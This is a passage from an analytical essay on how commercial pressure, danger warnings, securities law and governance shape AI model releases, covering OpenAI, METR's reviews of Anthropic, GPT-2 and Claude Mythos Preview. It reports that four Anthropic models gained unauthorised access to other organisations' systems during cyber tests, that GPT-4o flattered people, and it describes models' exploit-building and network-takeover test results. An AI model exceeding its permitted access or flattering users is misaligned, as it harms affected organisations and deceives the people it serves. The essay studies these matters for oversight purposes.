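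The next day, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described its controls from training to release, including isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring their behaviour. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 had already shown that failed alignment tests could stop a release. Still, the company released two flagship models 75 days apart that autumn, compared with 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The controls may have slowed OpenAI's releases, but customers and outside testers had less time between models than before.

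### METR's review of Anthropic

A safety claim can be correct even if it is made before there is enough evidence to support it. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. METR published its assessment on 20 October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

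METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

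That conclusion is sound for now, but the reason for it will stop holding as models become more capable. METR's review also appeared about three months after the date it covered, which is longer than the gap between OpenAI's last two flagship models. An outside review this slow can lead a company to correct its methods, but it comes too late to have much effect on the release that prompted it.

Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing at the time and had an obvious interest in a reassuring answer, but the review doesn't show that money affected its claim. The company also let METR see the withheld examples, which made its monitoring look worse.

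### Investors, rivals and customers

Competition is the best-documented outside pressure on release dates. The Wall Street Journal linked GPT-4o's release date to Google's conference, and the Financial Times attributed the short tests of 2025 to competition. OpenAI also accounted for competition in its revised safety framework of April 2025, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

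In September 2026 Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. By the end of November the company was arguing that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. It was asking for rules that would bind its competitors too, which gave it a reason to stress this risk, but the argument matches what its testers had described a year and a half earlier.

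Customers also pressed for speed, though the evidence is thinner. The tester who called OpenAI reckless in 2025 said the company wanted to release o3 faster because demand for it was higher. Customers had also persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o within days of its removal. Siddiqui reported, however, that in September 2026 so many people were using GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that is turning customers away loses fewer sales by postponing its next model, unless that model is cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted the November models partly as more efficient, with better results from less output, so the capacity shortage may have made OpenAI more eager to release them.

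Evidence about investors is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round on 31 March 2025, about two weeks before it released o3, and xAI's $10 billion of new debt and equity became public about a week before it released Grok 4. Stein's model would instead predict the most hurry before the money was secure. Much of OpenAI's $40 billion was still to come, but part of it depended on changing the company's legal structure, not on releasing a model. None of the accounts of hurried testing described here includes an investor asking for an earlier release.

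Investors may influence a release date even when a company is responding to a rival, because competitive and financial pressure are hard to separate. Zhipu AI's shares fell by a third when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, so investors were part of the reason to fear a rival's launch. Board papers or messages to shareholders could show whether executives considered investors' reactions when they discussed a model's release date. Most of the accounts in this section come from testers, who wouldn't usually see those documents.

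Governments, by contrast, have pushed for slower releases. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. A public request like this also gives investors a reason for the delay that they can check.

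## Do warnings of danger also serve as promotion?

Developers sometimes announce that a system is too risky to release, and the announcement can attract more attention than a launch. A danger claim is a developer's statement that its own system could cause serious harm. As with a safety claim, outsiders struggle to check it without access to the system, and the developer chooses when to make it. A danger claim can also lead to a safety claim if the company later announces that new safeguards have made the system fit for sale.

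### Why a warning might advertise

A model must be very good with computers to help criminals break into a bank, so a company that warns of this danger also advertises the model's skill to customers and investors. Journalists are also more likely to report a threat to banks than a rise in a test score. If the company withholds the model, few people can show that the danger was exaggerated. By this argument, developers have a reason to overstate the danger of their systems.

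The first step works only for dangers that come from a system's abilities. Warning that a robotaxi sometimes fails to notice pedestrians doesn't help sell it, and OpenAI gained nothing by admitting that GPT-4o flattered people. If promotion drives danger claims, we would expect companies to talk far more about what their systems might do too well than about what they do badly. The second step is plausible, though attention doesn't always bring in money. The third depends on whether the company lets anyone else test the model.

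In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about a technology but predicts harm instead of the promised benefits. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, relays the writer Cory Doctorow's example that Meta tells investors it is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta has built a "mind-control ray" is repeating the sales pitch. By 2023 Vice was applying the idea to predictions that AI would kill everyone. Vinsel later added that critics drawn to the newest technologies neglect the ones already hurting people, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*.

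Vinsel's complaint is a good reason to check a promoter's claim, hopeful or frightening, before repeating it. It doesn't show that the claim is false, because a warning can be true and also be excellent advertising.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose, including invented news. The full version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. OpenAI withheld it because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019), including fake news, impersonation and spam, and released a version less than a tenth of the size. Headlines turned these concerns into "too dangerous to release".

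OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits at each size. In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that misuse of the August version or a finding by one of its research partners could change that plan.

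In November 2019, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It conceded that it couldn't know about every threat and that determined people could build such a model themselves. Two recent Brown University graduates had already done so in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, so the lack of trouble in that period was weak evidence that it was harmless. The model's release was a better test, because anyone could then download it, and no known disaster followed. OpenAI's worry about this particular model therefore looks exaggerated. Its more general prediction, that misuse would become more likely as machine-written text became more reliable, has held up better.

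The announcement made OpenAI famous. Less than four weeks later it set up a for-profit arm, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. This timing is consistent with the warning having served as promotion, but OpenAI had no product to sell in February, and the research itself may have impressed investors. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the company was creating an example of how to handle high-stakes research because the field would one day need such examples. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

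Clark's explanation is believable. But a rehearsal works just as well with a harmless model, so we can't infer much from his explanation about how dangerous OpenAI thought GPT-2 was.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Investors heard about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the company announced it, because an unsecured data store exposed details of the model in late March 2026. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell. ShareCompare (2026) reported that on 27 March CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5% and Tenable 8.3%. The bank Berenberg thought that nothing in the leak was new in principle. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) quoted analysts at Stephens, who expected such a model to increase cyber threats, which would give people more reason to buy security software.

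Investors could have sold those shares because they feared Anthropic as a competitor, rather than because the model frightened them. The same fear could explain why many of these shares had fallen further in February, after Anthropic introduced a tool that looks for flaws in software and suggests repairs. CrowdStrike lost nearly 10% and Tenable 12%, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, so we can't tell from these prices whether the danger claim made it more valuable.

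Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. More than 40 other organisations also got access.

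The warning was unusually specific. One flaw, present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Maintainers had repaired both by the time Anthropic described them. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Once that document is public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the details in April.

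Sceptics asked how much of this was new. Newport pointed out in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Anthropic had already said its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 such flaws, some of them decades old. The larger change was in exploiting the flaws. In several hundred attempts to attack the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks and Mythos Preview produced 181, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most concerned about the model's ability to combine flaws into a complete attack.

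These were Anthropic's own figures, but the British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

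Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This conclusion is narrower than the claims in much of the press coverage, but it supports the substance of Anthropic's warning.

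According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute found a few weeks later that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its forecast for such skills. The danger was real, but Anthropic's model was soon less exceptional than the company's announcement had suggested.

In June Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale with added safeguards. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called the pattern "scare, hype, release". He noted that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement now worked at Anthropic, including Clark and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that the company's valuation had jumped after the April warning.

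Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, so the sale was not a change of plan. Marcus's objection to the timing is stronger. Two months is a short time to build safeguards against a danger that Anthropic had described as severe for economies and national security, and on 1 June the company had filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing. The June release amounted to an ordinary claim of safety, and because the April warning was true, that claim needed stronger evidence.

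### What a warning costs

A company's warning that its AI is dangerous shows sincerity only if it costs the company more than the publicity is worth. People who defend such warnings usually argue that they do cost the company money, because withholding a model loses sales and talking about catastrophe invites regulation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that withholding a model as too dangerous costs a company $50 million in sales but brings publicity worth $20 million. If the model is in fact dangerous, withholding it also spares the company an expected $60 million in lawsuits and lost trust. Withholding a dangerous model then brings $80 million in benefits, which is more than the lost sales, while withholding a harmless one brings only $20 million. The company will therefore withhold only the dangerous model, and outsiders can believe its warning. If the publicity is worth $70 million,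 the company comes out ahead by withholding either model, and outsiders learn nothing about the danger from its decision.

Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview for about two months and promised up to $100 million in free usage credits. Free use costs a company less than its list price, and the partners were to pay once the credits ran out. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which of the two hypothetical cases is closer to the truth.

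Regulation was a more obvious drawback of such warnings. In mid-June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics said the company had helped bring the ban on itself. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), a Financial Times analysis republished in Ars Technica, counted about five words per 1,000 on risk, regulation or restrictions in Anthropic's public statements that year, roughly eight times OpenAI's rate. Both companies' valuations depend on selling their best models worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), so a lasting ban could have been very expensive.

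The warnings may not have caused the ban. Semafor reported that the White House was partly worried that an entity linked to China had used Mythos, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, although Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this with it. Anthropic also may not have expected the ban. Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) noted that an executive order signed earlier that month gave the government no way to stop a release. If Anthropic didn't expect the ban, the ban is poor evidence that its warnings were sincere, because a company seeking only publicity could also have failed to foresee it.

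Some critics think Anthropic wants regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering", 404 Media reported. He meant that Anthropic was frightening people to get rules that suited it. A ban on Anthropic's own products does not fit that plan well, although the plan could have backfired.

The argument that warnings serve as promotion is weakest when the people giving them have nothing to sell. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Many academics who warn about AI have no stake in any laboratory. They can still be wrong, and Vinsel would ask whether they had checked the developers' claims or just believed them.

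### Telling the two apart

Four tests help to separate an informative warning from an advertisement.

| Test | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the speaker | Low, as OpenAI had nothing to sell | Two months of general sales and some free use, set against great publicity |
| Specific content | Broad kinds of misuse | Particular flaws in named programs |
| Outside checks | Partners studied it, and others built a copy | A government institute confirmed much of the claim |
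| Consistency when money is at stake | Full release after nine months without evidence of misuse | A similar model on sale in two months, just after the listing papers |

Specific content and outside checks are the most useful tests of a warning, because outsiders can apply them without guessing what the company stood to gain. They show whether the danger is real, but not why the company warned about it. Simon Willison, a developer and blogger quoted by The Decoder, called "our model is too dangerous to release" a great way to build buzz, but added that he expected the caution to be warranted in this case.

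Consistency takes longer to judge because it requires comparing what a company tells the public about an ability's dangers with what it tells investors about that ability, and with what it does when caution becomes expensive.

### The day before Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's critics applied that last test in public on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), whose signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's three charges that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI but presented it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments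 to pause development even if rivals did not, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The first charge is the clearest example of the promotion argument, since the danger and the selling point are the same ability. It doesn't prove that the warnings were insincere. A company can believe that self-improving AI is both profitable and dangerous, and Anthropic's prospectus also contained risk warnings. The second charge is more telling, because a promise to pause unilaterally costs money to keep.

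The critics timed their statement carefully, as companies do. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), tied the statement to the coming listing, and the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a similar condemnation the same day. Some signatories run AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, has advised Anthropic's rival xAI, though for a symbolic one-dollar salary. Many other signatories, such as the mathematicians Peter Scholze and James Maynard, have no obvious commercial interest. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026).

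Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion, the largest listing ever. In a general reply to its safety critics, a spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially. That would explain why Anthropic both warns about powerful AI and builds it, but not why it gave up the promise to pause, unless it thinks that a developer that stops alone loses its influence over the others.

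## What the law requires and who can delay a release

People who bought Anthropic's shares can sue over misleading statements about safety, whereas critics could only argue that the statements were misleading. US securities law bans materially false or misleading statements to investors, but it is much more lenient toward promises than toward claims about the present.

### Four kinds of statement

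Suppose the hypothetical airport shuttle company has listed its shares and tells investors four things.

| Statement | Kind | When shareholders could win a fraud suit |
|---|---|---|
| "We expect to run without attendants by 31 December" | Forward-looking | The company gave no meaningful warning and knew the statement was false |
| "Safety comes first in everything we do" | Vague praise | Almost never |
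| "We believe our buses are safe without an attendant" | Opinion | The company didn't believe it, or hid facts that undermined it |
| "Our buses have completed 500,000 test miles" | Present fact | The figure was false, and managers knew this or were reckless |

With the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress wanted to let companies share forecasts without facing a lawsuit whenever one was wrong. Courts also ignore vague praise, which they call puffery, because they don't expect investors to rely on it.

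A false statement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court considers both the probability of the event and the size of its effect on the company. A 2% chance of losing half the company's value could well be material. Danger to other people matters mainly through its effect on the shares, so the test, like the share price, can miss harm beyond the company's total value.

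Under these rules, a company takes much more legal risk by inventing test results than by making promises. A company that is behind on testing therefore has a legal reason to miss its release date rather than lie about its test miles. It has much less reason to avoid a vague assurance, and releasing the buses without saying anything may carry even less legal risk. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence alone isn't fraud under the main anti-fraud rule, unless it makes something the company did say misleading.

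### Suits over self-driving cars

Tesla shareholders sued in California in February 2023, alleging that Tesla and Musk had overstated how well and how safely the company's driving software worked. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case in September 2024, partly because some of the statements concerned future plans, but she let the shareholders amend their complaint. Shareholders will find it hard to sue over dates that a company repeatedly missed if each date was a forecast.

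In August 2025, shareholders filed another suit in Texas, alleging that Tesla had hidden the risk that its robotaxis were dangerous. They pointed to a 6.1% fall in the share price over two days, after videos showed the cars making driving mistakes in Austin. But the shares had risen by more than that on the first trading day after the launch, so even after the fall they were slightly above their pre-launch price. Shareholders have to show that they lost money because the truth about a false statement came out, which is difficult when the price has barely changed overall.

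GM's shareholders sued in Michigan in December 2023, after California suspended Cruise's permits. They alleged that GM and Cruise had exaggerated what the cars could do. The 1995 law doesn't protect claims about present abilities, so such a case depends more on what the words meant, including how much remote help a car can have before it is misleading to call it "driverless".

TuSimple agreed in 2024 to pay $189 million to settle a suit alleging that it misled investors about the safety of its lorries and its dealings with Hydron. That is roughly 90 times the $2.1 million that Cruise paid in penalties over the pedestrian accident, most of it to NHTSA. The settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true, or how much of the money was for those about safety. But the prospect of paying this much gives a company some reason to check its safety claims before making them.

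### California's rule on catastrophic risk

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, applies a similar rule to protect the public. Developers of the most advanced AI models may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. The law covers specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it.

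SB 53 excuses a statement made in good faith only if it was also reasonable in the circumstances. Sincere optimism alone is therefore not a defence, which makes the law stricter than the securities rule for forecasts.

The penalties are small. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $1 million every eight minutes.

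California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It would be harder to prove that a company had misled people about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because there would be no visible event like a breach to point to.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The risk factors filled more than 90 pages and ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta listed, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic warned that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, though it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing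 goals of their own.

Lawyers add warnings to protect the company, so a long list of them isn't necessarily a sign of candour. But the law was unusually strict in the weeks before the listing. The 1995 protection for forecasts doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. Under a 1933 law, a company is liable for a material error in the prospectus for that sale, even if the error was innocent. Some courts have also ruled that a company misleads investors if it warns that something may happen when it already has.

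That matters for a disclosure about the speed of Anthropic's research. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, has a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet it by observing or expecting as much progress in one year as it would once have made in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model before the next one.

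In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which saw both versions, calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

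METR published a wider assessment on 5 November, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark index suggested 1.9, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

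Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

### Did the listing hasten the disclosure?

Anthropic changed its account of the threshold twice in 15 days.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
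|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and no current model exceeded the threshold |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | It didn't consider that this model met the threshold, but was uncertain |
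| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. Trading began on 19 November.

Disclosure law could explain this sequence. Given the rulings on hypothetical warnings, a lawyer would want to change "may not identify" an acceleration to having "in the past not identified" one. The news appeared in the document where omitting it could have cost Anthropic the most money, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

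But Anthropic was also under other pressures. METR's staff finished their work on 29 October, between the first two filings, so Anthropic may have been responding to the same evidence and arguments. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration. Anthropic's policy also required it to consider expected progress, whether or not it was selling shares, and the Mythos 5.2 report promised more on the subject soon. To separate these causes, we would need to know when Anthropic's managers made the determination and whether they had planned to announce it anyway.

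If the listing did hasten the disclosure, the law brought forward a warning, whereas the argument about investor pressure would predict an earlier reassuring safety claim. The warning wasn't entirely bad news for investors, though. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the use of AI to improve AI as the company's core business plan.

Meeting the threshold also didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy describes plans such as recording critical development work and watching for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

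### Who decides at Anthropic

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. A board committee helps oversee safety.

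The trust is Anthropic's most unusual safeguard. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They choose four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three through a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which has condemned Anthropic, pointed out that the trustees don't make day-to-day decisions (Tangermann, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, 2026). If the trustees objected to a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model might be on sale before they succeeded.

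Anthropic can dissolve the trust if all seven co-founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve, so any one founder can block this. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. NPR put each founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the holdings of the 5,300 employees at about $232 billion. The employee holdings average about $44 million per person, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost the average employee about $2.2 million on paper.

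Outside shareholders can do little to protect the trust. Sharma explains that an investor or group can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of a defined set of voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so only very large investors could qualify, even though that set excludes some shares.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but his offer was so high that their duty to shareholders required them to accept it. A public benefit corporation has more freedom to refuse. Experts told Ortutay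 that it also has wide leeway to decide what benefits the public. Its directors can therefore choose a costly delay, but they don't have to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so someone harmed by a model can't sue on those grounds.

Delaware courts also expect directors of ordinary companies to make a good-faith effort to monitor the safety risks most central to the business. After two crashes of the 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of the plane, and the directors settled for $237.5 million in 2021. Directors must have a working system for learning about dangers, but a board that hears the evidence and releases the product anyway has usually met this duty.

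### The pause commitment and Amodei's pledge

From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, the company replaced that commitment with plans for its own conduct and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The argument for the change is that a laboratory that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The drawback is that managers will now make the decision under pressure instead of following a rule set in advance.

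The change came about three months before Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft filing. The timing is weak evidence of motive, since the company could have worried about rivals without planning to go public.

On the day trading began, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that it would not give in to business or political pressure, and NPR quotes him as saying that the money strengthened its resolve. Stein's model partly supports this last claim, because a company that has just raised money needs a high share price less. But employees could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth still depended on later share prices.

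A shareholder would find the pledge hard to enforce, because it concerns the future and sets no standard for "confidence". It also sounds less conditional than the policy, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The pledge only partly fits the earlier account of when promises bind, because it has a named promiser but no date, and nobody has a clear right to respond if Anthropic breaks it. SB 53 may give the pledge more force if the state could show that the company was misleading people about how it manages catastrophic risk.

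### Making a delay possible

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that a company can stop a release without being ordered to. Sharma wants companies to make such decisions less dependent on the people in charge. A company should specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, and who can override it. It should record the reasons for an override before the release, and there should be consequences for bypassing the rules.

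Few laboratories come close to this. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who could veto a decision. The scores measure what companies had written down in 2025, not how they behave, so a careful company with a vague document would score poorly.

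Sharma also suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief estimate the cost of a 90-day delay. Public figures allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. Its revenue and operating loss imply costs of about $17.5 billion in the third quarter, including $2 billion in non-cash costs. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing. Even with no revenue, it could have covered about eight quarters of such costs, and delaying one model wouldn't stop customers from paying for the others.

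Rijo reports that Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing, over about two decades. That is about $11 billion every 90 days if the payments are spread evenly, which they may not be. The company could therefore afford a three-month delay. It would lose ground to rivals and perhaps some of its market value, so clear authority to pause matters more for Anthropic than a reserve fund. The same calculation would give a very different result for a start-up with four months of cash.

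Requiring outside approval would take the release decision away from people who own shares in the company. Britain's railway inspectors could withhold approval in the 1840s, while METR, even with its unusual access, could only publish its opinion. An examiner whom investors trust could also reduce the financial cost of a justified delay, as in the illustration of the late driverless service, but this works less well if the company redacts the examiner's evidence. Outside reviews can take longer than the gap between two models.

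A government with the power to block any model could use it against a company that criticizes it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic warned investors its public positions on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Requiring the government to publish its standard in advance and give written reasons for its decisions would reduce this risk.

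### Agreeing to slow down together

In September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was then gathering evidence that Anthropic's own pace had doubled. Amodei's call is consistent with Anthropic's acceleration if he thinks that slowing down helps only when others do it too.

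Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both safety and speed. The regulator would cap the chance of catastrophe in any month at about 1%, and no advance would arrive more than a year late, so that a foreign rival can't catch up. Gan's starting figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development goes at full speed.

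In this scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a laboratory's computers working on safety, the laboratory needs 17.2 months or more to finish this research. Full-speed development would take a year and a half, so with the permitted year of delay the laboratory has 30 months in total. A regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as assumed. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a regulator who makes both promises doesn't know whether they can be kept.

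Gan proposes doing the safety research first. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a laboratory that waits a year has four times as much. It can then follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. In one version, at the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including all of the value from the first two years. A listed company would struggle to persuade its shareholders to accept that plan. If safety research is as productive as assumed, another version needs only seven and a half months of safety work first, and customers lose about 4%.

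These results depend on the forecasters' judgements, and the rival in the model never reacts. The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds, because a laboratory could stay at 1% a month for 30 months and still run a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%.

Limiting risk requires measuring it, so OpenAI has suggested limiting AI's ability instead. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the actual next word a higher probability.

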